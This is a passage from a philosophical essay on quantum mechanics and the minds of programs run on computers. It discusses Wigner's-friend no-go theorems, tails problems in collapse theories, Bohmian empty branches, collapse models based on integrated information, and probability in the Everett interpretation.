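In *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022) try to close this loophole. They give the role of Charlie to a human-level artificial intelligence on a quantum computer, and replace references to observers with assumptions about thoughts. They keep the assumption of Local Agency. Physical Supervenience means that every thought depends on a physical process in a limited region of space and time, so we can say when and where the program had it. Ego Absolutism means that my own communicable thoughts are absolutely real, not just real relative to a branch or another observer.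 Friendliness means that if a system shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine, it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine.

The theorem is that these four assumptions can't all be true if two technologies are possible: human-level artificial intelligence, and large, fast quantum computers that can run it. It doesn't assume that quantum mechanics applies to everything. Wiseman and colleagues point out that people who think quantum theory needs no interpretation don't deny any of the four assumptions or the two about technology, so the theorem rules out their position.

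It doesn't determine which assumption is false. Bohm's theory gives up Local Agency. Most Everettians give up Ego Absolutism, because they hold that a person who thinks "I saw 25" has that thought only in one branch. Chalmers would also have to give it up if he kept the Everett interpretation. He could accept Friendliness for a program organized like a human brain, but not for every program that merely behaves as intelligently as a person. Theories in which superposed minds collapse reject other assumptions.

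Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, found a gap in the proof. Its assumptions don't rule out a change in the number of thinkers during the experiment. If one program becomes two thinkers when it observes the particle, and one again when Alice reverses the observation, no single thought can serve as Charlie's result. Kent argues that this could happen even in one-world versions of quantum theory, so the theorem needs a further assumption to rule it out.

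Kent also doubts that intelligence is enough for the theorem. Wiseman and colleagues refer to thoughts rather than consciousness because thoughts are easier to identify and less controversial. Kent thinks their reasons for treating another system's thoughts as real hold only if the system is conscious. If he is right, an experiment with an intelligent but unconscious program would leave the original escape route open.

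### How far the experiments have come

In the first experiment designed to test Local Friendliness, published in 2020, the path of a single photon served as Charlie. The results violated the inequalities, but they refute Local Friendliness only if a photon can be an observer, and few people think it can.

Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, gave Charlie something to do. They built four tiny agents as reversible circuits and ran them on one of IBM's quantum processors. The simplest records a bit and sets a switch accordingly. Another records a bit and guesses the result of a later measurement, for which quantum theory allows 75 per cent accuracy. Two agents bet on the later measurement, one always staking the same amount and the other choosing its stake according to the bit it has recorded. All four broke the inequality:

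| Agent | Value of $S$ on the processor |
|---|---|
| Sets a switch | 0.465 |
| Guesses | 0.435 |
| Bets a fixed stake | 0.378 |
| Chooses its stake | 0.306 |

An ideal machine would give 0.83 each time. The most elaborate agent, which needed the most gates, gave the lowest value because Alice's second setting requires her to undo everything the agent has done.

The circuit only carries out a betting policy that the experimenters worked out in advance, so these agents don't reason. It uses two bits of memory and, in its longest version, nine two-bit gates. The processor also selected Alice's and Bob's settings itself, and all the parts were on one chip, so a signal slower than light could have passed between them. Errors in reading Charlie's record also loosen the bound. By the formula that Laux and Cavalcanti use, the most elaborate agent's result still violates the bound only if Alice misreads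 the record in fewer than about 7 per cent of runs.

The full experiment would need far greater distances. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA case study, puts Alice's and Bob's laboratories at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to cover that distance, which gives the program time to have a thought before any signal could arrive. The case study judged that human-level artificial intelligence and a suitable quantum computer both appeared feasible within decades. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), however, describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future. Laux and Cavalcanti see the quantum computer as the main obstacle, because artificial intelligence has advanced remarkably since Wiseman and colleagues made their proposal, while quantum hardware lags far behind.

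## Theories in which superpositions collapse or only one term is occupied

Chalmers used the preservation claim to defend the Everett interpretation, but the claim matters even if that interpretation is false, because collapse theories also allow machines to be in superpositions, sometimes for a long time. McQueen (2015) explains in *Four Tails Problems for Dynamical Collapse Theories* that in the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, each particle has a probability of about $10^{-16}$ per second of collapsing, and one collapse affects every particle entangled with it. If two runs of a computer put $10^{23}$ particles in different places, the superposition lasts about a ten-millionth of a second. If the runs of an isolated machine differ in the positions of only a million particles, the superposition lasts about 300 years on average, and someone who accepts the theory still has to decide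 what the machine computes during that time.

### What a collapse leaves behind

A collapse multiplies the quantum state by a bell-shaped curve in the position of one particle. The curve is about $10^{-7}$ metres wide and never reaches zero. A collapse to an exact point would give the particle an enormous spread of momentum, and experiments would have detected the extra energy.

Suppose a particle in the squaring machine is in one place if the machine is squaring 5 and two thousandths of a millimetre away if it is squaring 10. A collapse centred on the first place multiplies the amplitude of the other run by $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. The machine is then in the state

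$$c\,|P\rangle + d\,|Q\rangle ,$$

where $d$ is extremely small but not zero. This is the tails problem. Wallace's survey *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007) divides it into two.

The problem of bare tails is that a particle whose wave extends everywhere isn't strictly inside any region. Albert and Loewer proposed that a particle counts as being in a region if nearly all its squared amplitude lies there, which *Losing Your Marbles in Wavefunction Collapse Theories* calls the standard solution. "Nearly all" is vague, but so are most statements about where large objects are. Wallace (2014), in *Life and death in the tails of the GRW wave function*, adds that ordinary quantum evolution also produces such tails, so collapse theories have no special difficulty with them.

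The problem of structured tails arises in collapse theories. The small term $d\,|Q\rangle$ contains a complete machine. McQueen argues that if the large term has enough structure for there to be a machine that squares 5, then the small term has enough for there to be one that squares 10. The two terms have the same kind of structure, and a low amplitude doesn't remove any of it. His argument doesn't assume the Everett interpretation, but it leads to many worlds.

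One can stipulate that only large terms contain objects, but McQueen thinks this leaves a gap like the one "measurement" leaves in the textbook theory. Everettians treat squared amplitudes as probabilities, so they also have to explain why squared amplitudes matter, but they have at least tried to derive the connection. Another version of the theory adds a density of matter spread through space, calculated from the quantum state. In that version the remnant is very thin matter, but it still has the shape of a machine.

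In a third version, matter consists of "flashes", one at the place and time of each collapse. Collapses almost never centre on the remnant, so it contains almost no matter. But a register of $10^{12}$ particles would flash only about once every three hours, so most of the values it held would come and go without a flash. McQueen sets this version aside because flashes arguably can't make up large objects.

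### Whether the remnants still compute

Chalmers's definition of implementation doesn't mention amplitude, and he has said that he sees no reason to treat small terms differently from large ones. One possible reason is that, in an imperfect machine, the register version of his proof covers only terms that are large compared with the machine's errors, and no machine has errors as small as $10^{-87}$. But the surroundings normally hold different records of the remnant and of a stray error from the main run, so the two can't cancel and the remnant continues to follow the program.

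If amplitude doesn't affect whether a computation is implemented, a collapse never ends a computation, because it shrinks the other terms without removing them. A digital mind that saw the numeral 10 goes on thinking about it after the state has collapsed to 5. The collapse theory then contains the same minds as Everett's theory. It can't explain why they should expect the usual statistics, because minds in tiny terms can't detect that their terms are tiny.

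Wallace found that collapses do affect matter inside the remnants. The bell-shaped curve slopes across each particle there, so it shrinks the side nearer the main term less than the far side. This shifts the particle slightly towards its counterpart. If the counterpart is a metre or more away, the shift is enough to throw a proton or neutron out of its nucleus, so matter in the remnant becomes radioactive. A cat in this position would receive about 100 rem of radiation a year from its own body, and a dose of about 400 rem can be fatal. Wallace concludes that observers will almost certainly either see the statistics that quantum mechanics predicts or eventually die of radiation sickness. He says this strictly speaking solves the problem, but doubts it will satisfy many people.

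It helps less with computers. Wallace estimates that the rate of decay falls with the square of the distance, so at a thousandth of a millimetre it is a trillion times lower than at a metre. If a calculation moves nothing large, its remnant could run almost undisturbed.

Wallace's own remedy is a collapse curve that falls to exactly zero beyond about ten times its width. This erases distant remnants, so nothing is left there that could carry out a computation. McQueen argues that replacing the bell-shaped curve creates a new conflict with relativity.

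### Unoccupied runs in Bohm's theory

Suppose that, in Bohm's theory, the squaring machine's particles take part in the run that starts with 5. The run that starts with 10 still has its full amplitude in the guiding wave, so we can't dismiss that run on the grounds that its amplitude is too small.

Deutsch complained in 1996 that pilot-wave theories are parallel-universe theories "in a state of chronic denial", and Harvey Brown and Wallace developed the objection in 2005. The guiding wave is real, since it affects the particles, and it goes through every step of both runs of the computation. The particles have no effect on the wave. If the pattern in the wave is enough for an observer in Everett's theory, then adding particles elsewhere can't remove that observer.

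Defenders of Bohm's theory reply that computers and brains are made of particles. The wave determines how the particles move, but no object is made of it. On this view, an unoccupied run describes what a machine would do if particles were there, but contains no machine or mind.

The reply is consistent, but Chalmers can't easily use it. He allows neurons, silicon chips and slips of paper to support the same mind, so he would need a reason to exclude a wave. He might appeal to his requirement that each part occupy its own region of space, because the wave assigns an amplitude to every arrangement of all the particles together and isn't spread through ordinary space. But Everett's theory contains only the wave, so this argument would rule out computation in his theory too.

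An unoccupied run can also affect the particles while the machine is isolated. For example, a Hadamard gate turns a bit in the state $|+\rangle$ into 0 every time only because both terms are present, and in Bohm's theory one of them is unoccupied. The unoccupied term is therefore more than a description of what might have happened. This doesn't show that the term computes, because a Bohmian can say that it influences a machine without being one. But anyone who thinks the right organization is enough for a mind, whatever has that organization, should expect Bohm's theory to contain the same minds as Everett's.

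### Consciousness that resists superposition

If consciousness causes collapse, as Wigner proposed, a superposition of two experiences can't last. Chalmers and McQueen say a property resists superposition if a law of nature makes superpositions of its values collapse, and they apply this idea to the physical states that correspond to experiences. When a person reads a detector that is in a superposition, the superposition spreads to the person's eyes and brain. Once it reaches the states that correspond to experience, the brain and the detector collapse together.

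The simplest version forbids superpositions of experiences altogether, but the quantum Zeno effect rules it out. To get from one state to an orthogonal one, a system has to pass through superpositions of the two. Suppose a magnetic field turns a spin from $|0\rangle$ to $|1\rangle$ in one second, and an experimenter checks it $n$ times at equal intervals. The probability that every check finds $|0\rangle$ is

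$$\cos^{2n}\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right),$$

which is 78 per cent for 10 checks, 97.6 per cent for 100 and 99.75 per cent for 1,000. With constant checking, the spin never turns. A law that forbade superpositions of experiences would have the same effect as constant checking, so nobody's experience could change. As Chalmers and McQueen put it, we could never wake up from a nap.

They therefore allow these superpositions but make them unstable, borrowing a theory by Philip Pearle in which collapse is gradual and random. Pearle compares collapse to two gamblers who bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them has all the money. A gambler who starts with 60 of the 100 dollars wins 60 per cent of the time. Similarly, the squared amplitudes of two terms fluctuate until one is close to 1 and the other is close to 0. The probability that a term's squared amplitude ends up close to 1 equals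 its initial value.

Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, to specify which states correspond to which experiences. In this theory, a system's amount of consciousness is given by $\Phi$, which measures how far the system's causal powers exceed those of its parts taken separately. A more detailed mathematical description, which Chalmers and McQueen call the Q-shape, gives the kind of experience. They don't endorse the theory, but it is precise and provides a distance between any two Q-shapes. In their model, superpositions of different Q-shapes collapse, and do so faster the further apart the Q-shapes are.

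### Whether Chalmers changed his mind

In Chalmers's account in *The Conscious Mind*, the Schrödinger equation always holds, and each term of a superposed brain has its own subject. In the collapse model, a single subject is briefly in a superposition of experiences whose amplitudes match those of the brain states.

Chalmers and McQueen say they don't know what a superposition of two experiences would be like. It wouldn't be like double vision, because people with double vision report seeing two objects. The option they take most seriously is an unfamiliar experience that combines the two and that nobody could notice or report. Another is that the subject has each experience but no experience of having both. A third, close to Chalmers's earlier answer, is that there are several subjects, but they set this aside as extravagant because subjects would keep coming into and going out of existence.

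Chalmers has not abandoned his earlier approach. He and McQueen say they are exploring collapse models without endorsing them and have considerable sympathy for many worlds, and they cite chapter 10 of *The Conscious Mind*. By the time they wrote this, Chalmers had already given up OPUS as a general claim, for reasons unrelated to collapse.

The two approaches conflict, though. If every term hosts a subject, however small its amplitude, a collapse caused by consciousness leaves other subjects in the tails. Chalmers and McQueen put off the tails problem because all collapse theories share it. But their theory can leave a single experience only if a solution to the problem shows that the tails contain no minds.

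### A system with two elements

Chalmers and McQueen illustrate their model with a dyad, a system of two binary elements, $A$ and $B$, that swap values at every step. McQueen, Durham and Müller analyse the dyad in detail in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2026). All four of its states have the same nonzero $\Phi$, so according to integrated information theory the dyad is slightly conscious, and equally so in each state.

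The Q-shapes differ. To find them, one fixes one element at its actual value, lets the other be 0 or 1 at random, and lists the states that could come next:

| State $(A, B)$ | Next state, given only $A$ | Next state, given only $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) or (1, 0) | (0, 0) or (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 1) | (0, 0) or (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) or (1, 0) | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) or (1, 1) | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |

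The same calculation for the previous step gives the same lists, because exchanging the values twice restores them. No two rows match, so on this version of the theory the four states are four different experiences. An experimenter could start with $A$ in $|0\rangle$ and $B$ in $|+\rangle$. One step later, the dyad would be in the state

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle + |10\rangle\big),$$

a superposition of two kinds of experience that involves only one level of $\Phi$.

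If only differences in $\Phi$ caused collapse, this superposition would last. So would the superposition of someone who sees a blue screen in one term and a green screen in the other, if both experiences have the same $\Phi$. Chalmers and McQueen think such a theory fails to explain why people have definite experiences, so they make collapse depend on Q-shapes instead.

The problem of the preferred basis arises again here. The dyad exchanges $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ just as it exchanges 0 and 1, so its behaviour doesn't favour either basis. McQueen and colleagues assume that the definite experiences belong to 0 and 1, and note that every collapse theory has to postulate a preferred basis.

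$\Phi$ also depends on what counts as a part of the system. McQueen and colleagues imagine two photons in optical cables that cross without touching. If the elements are the photons, each keeps its own polarization, they don't interact, and $\Phi$ is zero. If the elements are two places that the photons pass through, the values swap and $\Phi$ isn't zero. McQueen and colleagues choose the places, because the theory favours the description with more integrated information. Chalmers's requirement that parts occupy fixed regions gives the same answer.

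### The cost of tracking experience

The main result of the 2026 paper concerns the rate of collapse. In the simplest models, a mathematical object called a collapse operator assigns a number to each definite state. The interference between two states with numbers $a_i$ and $a_k$ then fades at the rate

$$\tfrac{\omega}{2}\,(a_i - a_k)^2 ,$$

where $\omega$ sets the overall speed. If collapse is to follow differences in experience, similar experiences need numbers that are close together.

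A single operator can't achieve this even for the dyad. States that differ in one element have fairly similar Q-shapes, while states that differ in both have less similar ones. If (0, 0) is at zero on a line, (0, 1) and (1, 0) must be equally far from it, either at the same point or on opposite sides. They can't share a point, because their experiences differ, so they must be on opposite sides. The state (1, 1) must also be equally far from both of them, which puts it at zero with (0, 0), although those two experiences also differ.

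Two operators solve the problem, because the four states can then be placed at the corners of a square. But a general rule needs an operator for every independent feature of a Q-shape. By McQueen and colleagues' count, that means up to 27 operators for a dyad and 385 for three elements with three values each. The quantum version of the theory that Chalmers and McQueen used needs up to 99 for a dyad.

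The latest version of integrated information theory treats the dyad differently. It identifies an experience with the structure of a system's possible causes and effects, which is the same in all four of the dyad's states. The dyad therefore has the same experience in every state, and superposing the states does not superpose different experiences. A collapse law would still be complex, because it would have to track the many relations that each experience now contains. One system with five elements has more than 13,000 of these relations.

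The number of operators grows because these theories, like Chalmers's account of implementation, make experience depend on what a system would do in other circumstances. In Pearle's theory, collapse depends only on the actual distribution of mass. McQueen and colleagues show that a collapse law sensitive to a system's organization would be very complicated, though they don't claim to refute the idea that consciousness causes collapse.

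### Collapse that depends on a single measure

In *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, Adrian Kent (2020) defends the simpler theory in which only $\Phi$ matters. He argues that seeing blue and seeing green almost certainly produce different values of $\Phi$ in human brains, because they excite different cells and bring up different memories. A tiny difference in $\Phi$ might be enough for a fast collapse. An experimenter could adjust the brightness of one screen until the values matched, but would have no way to know when they did. Even if they matched for a moment, noise in the brain would soon make them differ again.

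Artificial networks don't have this protection, because an engineer can give two states exactly the same $\Phi$. Kent notes that if they are mirror images with the same causal structure, integrated information theory should count them as the same experience. By this reasoning, the dyad's states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same experience, since exchanging the two elements turns one state into the other. But an engineer could also build a network with states that have equal $\Phi$ but different causal structures, and a superposition of those states would last.

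Kent doesn't think this refutes the theory, because nobody knows what such a network would experience. Perhaps consciousness disappears whenever a system is in a lasting superposition of different experiences. People would never have noticed, because their brains can't stay in such a state. This possibility is the opposite of what Chalmers claimed in 1996, and it also conflicts with organizational invariance if each term keeps the organization it would have alone.

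In 2018, Elias Okon and Miguel Ángel Sebastián developed a collapse theory based on $\Phi$ that relies on decoherence to make superpositions of equally conscious states very unlikely. Chalmers and McQueen answer that in a dark, isolated room, the surroundings affect the observer only through a screen, so decoherence doesn't make the values of $\Phi$ differ.

In *The Subjective-Objective Collapse Model*, Okon and Sebastián (2022) address a difficulty raised by Chalmers's own principle. If neurons and chips can support the same experience, conscious states may have no physical property in common, leaving it unclear what the collapse law could refer to. They solve this by defining an operator whose definite states, or eigenstates, are exactly the set of all conscious states, which they take to be orthogonal.

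The solution works mathematically, but someone has to decide in advance which states are conscious. The states $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$ of a digital mind's computer are orthogonal too, so the construction gives no reason to choose $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ over them. Also, if two eigenstates have the same value of $\Phi$, every superposition of them is an eigenstate with that value. Okon and Sebastián's proposal that only eigenstates are conscious therefore doesn't exclude a superposition of seeing blue and seeing green when the two states have equal $\Phi$.

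The tails problem also arises directly for Okon and Sebastián, because their collapse process brings a brain very close to an eigenstate but never quite to one. If a brain is conscious only in an exact eigenstate, no brain is ever conscious. They suggest either a tolerance like Albert and Loewer's or an added density of matter. They also argue that the Zeno effect need not stop experiences from changing, because collapse weakens as the state approaches an eigenstate and one can choose its strength to allow change. They may also have to make the strength depend on the number of particles, which happens automatically in Pearle's theory.

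### Tests on quantum computers

Tests of whether consciousness causes collapse, like Deutsch's experiment with an artificial observer, look for interference between states that are supposed to be different experiences. Chalmers and McQueen note that physicists had found interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms by 2019. This result already counts against any theory in which something as simple as position causes fast collapse.

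Small quantum computers could test the version based on Q-shapes. Chalmers and McQueen first considered the Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits only if a third bit is 1. Physicists have built a quantum Fredkin gate and put it into a superposition of swapping and not swapping. But information passes through the gate only one way, and such systems usually have a $\Phi$ of zero under integrated information theory. The test therefore needs a system with feedback, like the dyad, and Chalmers and McQueen suggest using trapped ions that exchange their states.

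They expect ordinary quantum mechanics to pass tests of this kind. If it does, integrated information theory and fast collapse can't both be right as they stand. A supporter could deny that systems with very low $\Phi$ are conscious, propose a slower collapse, or choose a different theory of consciousness. But if collapse were so slow that people's experiences often remained in superposition, there would be less reason to prefer collapse theories to many worlds.

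A failure to find interference would be harder to interpret, because decoherence also destroys interference. To distinguish collapse from decoherence, an experimenter would need to predict how the collapse rate depends on the experiences involved. McQueen and colleagues expect this calculation to be extremely difficult for any system complex enough to show the effect.

The most relevant test for digital minds would be to run a detailed simulation of a human brain on a quantum computer. If the simulation showed interference between different experiences, its computational structure would not be enough to cause collapse. Chalmers and McQueen note that some biological feature missing from the simulation might still cause it. But organizational invariance implies that the simulation would have the same experiences as the brain, so for anyone who accepts that principle, interference would be strong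 evidence that consciousness doesn't cause fast collapse.

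## What follows for minds run on computers

If no such collapse ever happens, brains are in superpositions just as often as computers are. A person listening to a Geiger counter near a weakly radioactive rock, for example, would soon be in a superposition of having heard a click and having heard nothing. People are conscious anyway, so superposition alone can't destroy the organization that experience depends on, and it isn't a reason to deny experience to machines in particular.

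This parity argument removes only one objection, and someone can still hold that silicon lacks a biological property that experience needs. Rejecting collapse doesn't commit someone to conscious programs either. Everett's biographer, Peter Byrne, implied otherwise when he remarked, as Aaronson reports, that one has to accept Dennett's view of the mind as a computational process before one can accept Everett. But Albert and Loewer's many-minds interpretation does without collapse and doesn't say that minds are computations.

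### Differences between neurons and hardware

Brains and conventional computers are alike in that neither is isolated from its surroundings and nobody can undo what either has done. A brain is warm and wet, a working chip is hot, and the surroundings of both soon record information that distinguishes the terms of a superposition. Quantum computers differ from both brains and conventional computers in these respects, so isolation and reversibility don't separate computers in general from brains.

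Exact copying is a better candidate. Suppose a device copies a quantum bit perfectly when the bit is 0 or 1. By linearity, it acts on a bit in the state $|+\rangle$ and a blank bit as follows:

$$|+\rangle|0\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle + |11\rangle\big).$$

The result is an entangled pair, not two bits that are each in $|+\rangle$. No device can copy every quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). A program on an ordinary computer is easy to copy because its register values are orthogonal states. Aaronson thinks a brain's behaviour might depend on details that no one could read without damaging it, such as the configuration of its sodium-ion channels. If so, a person has a good reason to refuse to be killed and rebuilt on Mars from emailed data, because the copy would lack those details.

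Nobody knows whether brains depend on such details. Even if they do, that difference doesn't make superposition more harmful to a chip than to a brain. A quantum computer in an unknown superposition can't be copied either, so some machines would be like brains in this respect. Treating chips and brains differently would require the further claim that anything copyable lacks experience. Chalmers's argument from noise counts against that claim, since a brain can't rely on details that random fluctuations swamp.

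### Two machines and four assumptions

An ordinary data-centre machine leaks traces of its register values all the time. An error-corrected quantum computer is built to prevent this. It spreads each bit of the program's data over several physical bits, in the simplest case like this:

$$a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; a|000\rangle + b|111\rangle .$$

The machine repeatedly checks whether neighbouring bits agree. The checks reveal a flipped bit but not whether the data bit is 0 or 1, so the superposition survives. This code doesn't detect errors that change the sign of a term, so practical codes are larger.

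The table shows whether each machine could host experience if it ran a program with the organization of a conscious brain. It does not imply that any existing program has that organization.

| Assumption | Data-centre machine | Error-corrected quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS' holds, and decoherence fixes the basis | Yes, with one run in each branch | Only if potential decoherence is enough |
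| Every basis counts | Yes | Yes, perhaps with extra minds |
| Experience requires irreversibility | No on Aaronson's version | No |
| Consciousness causes collapse | Yes | Yes, but different experiences would stop interfering |

OPUS' gives no clear answer for the quantum computer, because no information about the program's data reaches the surroundings, so they select no basis for it. One could use the basis in which the data would decohere if the protection failed. Anyone who accepts organizational invariance has a reason to use that basis, since sealing a machine doesn't change how its parts affect one another.

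If every basis counts, both machines still run the program in the register basis. In the data centre, contact with the air disrupts most programs in other bases. The quantum computer has no such contact to disrupt them, although AND operations leave a complicated program without definite values in many of those bases. So the quantum computer could contain extra minds, but nobody has shown that a realistic one would.

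Aaronson's condition excludes both machines. The quantum computer fails because the heat from its error checks carries information about faults and not about the simulated thoughts. The data-centre machine fails because someone could copy its digital state and predict what it will do. A looser condition, requiring only that the program's data leave permanent traces, would admit the data-centre machine but still exclude the quantum computer.

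If consciousness causes collapse, either a classical or a quantum computer could be conscious while running a program on one definite input, because there would be no superposition of experiences to collapse. If a quantum computer ran a conscious program on a superposition of two inputs that produce different experiences, the superposition would collapse to one of those experiences. Error correction could not prevent this, because it repairs faults in a few physical bits, whereas the collapse would affect the data encoded across all of them.

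### Whether two inputs make two subjects

Suppose a quantum event gives a digital mind the numeral 5 in one term of the superposition and 10 in another. Chalmers would count two subjects because nobody can have two entire experiences at once. But we also need to know whether the machine contains two separate computations.

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) gives a test for whether a system contains one computer or two, using a classical computer made of thick copper wires. Drawing an imaginary plane lengthwise through every wire and component changes nothing, so there is still one computer. If a sheet of insulation replaces the plane, the same currents flow as before, but each half could now respond to an input of its own. Bostrom concludes that there are then two computers and, if the program is conscious, two streams of experience, even while the two halves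 run in perfect step.

Mallah considers a similar condition. Two runs are independent if one could start each of them in any of its formal states, whatever the state of the other. Neither rule was designed only for superposed machines, and Bostrom's examples are all classical, but the condition gives a clear result for Vaidman's computer. When a particle records which key went down, one could change the second run without touching the first:

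$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|\text{up}\rangle|P\rangle + |\text{down}\rangle|Q\rangle\big) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|\text{up}\rangle|P\rangle + |\text{down}\rangle|P\rangle\big).$$

Without the particle, the same change turns $|P\rangle + |Q\rangle$ into $|P\rangle + |P\rangle$, which is a single run after normalisation. So one program on two inputs passes the test for two subjects if something outside the program records the input. A spare quantum bit inside a sealed computer is enough to hold that record, and the two subjects would last only as long as the record does.

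Aaronson asks whether a computer that simulates a brain three times and then takes a majority vote creates three minds. On Bostrom's account, the answer depends on how long the runs stay separate. If a circuit has two copies of every logic gate but joins their outputs immediately, neither copy does enough on its own to support an experience. Three complete simulations that meet only for a final vote should therefore produce three minds, but adding physical bits to an error-corrected computer should not produce more minds, because the computer compares those bits throughout the calculation.

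### Why there is no exact number of branches

In the data centre, records build up gradually in the surroundings. Suppose the two possible states of each stray particle have an overlap of 0.9. If two branches count as separate once the total overlap falls below 0.1, the split takes 22 particles; with a threshold of 0.001, it takes 66. Vaidman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), accepts that there is no precise moment of splitting. It defines worlds only well enough for practical purposes, because words such as "object" and "position" have no exact definition either.

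The branches also keep dividing. If ten two-way quantum events leave records in one branch and twenty do so in the other, the first splits into about a thousand branches and the second into about a million. Most of these may differ only in a few photons that the digital mind never notices. If each branch counted as a separate subject, the photons emitted by a warm wall near the computer would change the number of subjects.

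One could avoid the problem by saying that identical experiences are a single experience, however many systems produce them. Bostrom calls this view Unification and rejects it in favour of Duplication, the view that two identical brains have two experiences. Unification implies that making a second copy of a brain in severe pain adds no pain. It also implies that if the universe is infinite and contains every possible human brain state, nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

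Everett's theory raises the same difficulty even in a finite universe, because it implies that a vast range of possible experiences occur in branches with tiny amplitudes. Duplication alone doesn't solve the problem here, because it requires adding up experiences whose number isn't well defined. An Everettian needs a way to compare branches without counting them, and squared amplitude is the obvious candidate.

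### Byrne and Hall on missing probabilities

Let the quantum event favour the numeral 5 by 90 to 10, so that the state becomes

$$\sqrt{0.9}\,|\text{up}\rangle|P\rangle + \sqrt{0.1}\,|\text{down}\rangle|Q\rangle .$$

Textbook quantum mechanics gives the mind a 90 per cent probability of seeing 5. Byrne and Hall object that Everett's theory has no counterpart to this statement. On Everett's theory both results occur, and the initial state determines everything that follows, so there seems to be nothing for the 90 per cent to be a probability of. They conclude that Everett's theory has less content than the textbook theory.

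Everett answered by assigning each branch a measure equal to its squared amplitude and asking what a typical observer's records would look like. If the digital mind repeats the experiment 100 times, there are $2^{100}$ possible sequences of results. About 96 per cent of them contain between 40 and 60 fives, but if each sequence is weighted by its squared amplitude, those with between 84 and 96 fives make up about 97 per cent of the total. Experiments agree with the weighted calculation. But that calculation assumes the weighting it was meant to explain, and Barrett (2019) argues in *Typical Worlds* that Everett's theory needs significant auxiliary assumptions to reach its predictions.

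Vaidman replies to Byrne and Hall with a case in which there is a fact that an observer doesn't know. An experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and while he sleeps, assistants move him to room A or room B depending on the result of a quantum measurement. When he wakes with his eyes closed, he doesn't know, in either branch, which room he is in. Operators could put a digital mind in the same position by pausing the program, moving it to one of two servers depending on the result, and restarting it before it received any new input.

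Vaidman then postulates that the observer's confidence in each result should equal that result's squared amplitude. Both successors of the digital mind should be 90 per cent confident that they are on the first server, although one of them is wrong. Vaidman points out that orthodox quantum mechanics also needs a postulate for its probabilities, so Byrne and Hall can't object that only Everett's theory needs one. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory has less content, but it doesn't explain why the successors' confidence should be 90 per cent rather than 50.

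His encyclopedia entry uses further measurements to argue for the number. In the 5 branch, someone measures a quantum system with nine equally weighted possible results, none of which matters to anyone. The 5 branch, which has a weight of 0.9, splits into nine branches that each have the same weight as the single 10 branch, 0.1. Nine of the ten equal branches then contain a mind that has seen 5. The argument assumes that equal weights deserve equal confidence and that the extra measurement doesn't change the probability of seeing 5. Someone who counts branches would reject the second assumption and say that the measurement raised the probability from one half to nine tenths.

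The server case also has a problem that is harder to see in the case with rooms. Before the program receives new input, it is in the same computational state on both machines. Under Unification there would be one experience, and the question "Which server am I on?" might have no answer. Vaidman and McQueen raise a related objection to a derivation by Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, in which the observer's state doesn't change during the measurement. They argue that such an observer hasn't yet branched and so has nothing to be ignorant of. A digital mind can use Vaidman's reply only if moving it to different hardware is enough to make two subjects.

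### Probabilities from betting and from extra minds

In 1999 Deutsch tried to derive the probabilities from rational choice, and Wallace later made the assumptions explicit. They define an agent's probabilities by the bets it accepts. Suppose a ticket pays \$10 if a digital mind sees 5. If the mind values the ticket at exactly \$9, it gives that result a probability of 90 per cent. They then try to prove that any other valuation would be irrational. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about fine differences in how branches divide. Critics ask why a rational agent has to accept this assumption, which rules out branch counting.

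Albert and Loewer (1989), in *Two No-Collapse Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, add real chances instead. They observe that a person in a superposition of two beliefs will report having a definite belief. If we trust the report, the physical state can't be a complete description of the person. They reject the usual explanation, that worlds split, partly because the quantum state doesn't determine which worlds there are, and partly because worlds that literally multiplied would keep creating new mass. They therefore add a set of minds to each brain. When the brain's state divides, each mind moves at random to one of the new brain states, with a probability equal to that state's squared amplitude.

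In the 90-to-10 case, every mind has a 90 per cent chance of seeing 5. The set of minds has to be infinite so that no branch runs out of them. If a brain started with 100 minds, an average of 0.1 would be left in a branch where the 10 per cent result occurred three times in a row, so most such branches would contain a body that talks about its experiences but has none.

This gives Byrne and Hall the probabilities they asked for, and the physical world stays deterministic and free of action at a distance. However, as Albert and Loewer admit, nothing physical determines which later mind continues an earlier one. *Locality and Mentality in Everett Interpretations I* (Felline and Bacciagaluppi 2013) examines how the mind still depends on the body. Chalmers, being a dualist, might accept such a law for brains and programs alike. But starting a conscious program would then create infinitely many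 minds. Infinite sets of minds can't be compared by counting their members, so saying that nine tenths of them see 5 requires a measure on the minds, which again comes from the squared amplitudes.

### Whether a smaller amplitude means less experience

A subject can't feel its own amplitude. According to the encyclopedia entry, lights look equally bright to a subject however small its measure of existence. Linearity guarantees that the mind in the 10 per cent branch would report the same brightness. But that branch might still contain less experience, in the sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two people are in the same pain.

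Bostrom argues that the quantity of experience can be fractional. Suppose a computer's gates usually follow their rules but sometimes produce random outputs, and that on one run they all happen to give the right results. The machine has implemented the program if its gates are nearly perfect, but has only imitated it by luck if they are completely random. Bostrom thinks any sharp line between these cases would be arbitrary, so the quantity of experience should vary smoothly. Such a machine might have 0.85 of a mind. Its experience would not be dim or confused, just as a second person in identical pain doesn't make the first person's pain sharper.

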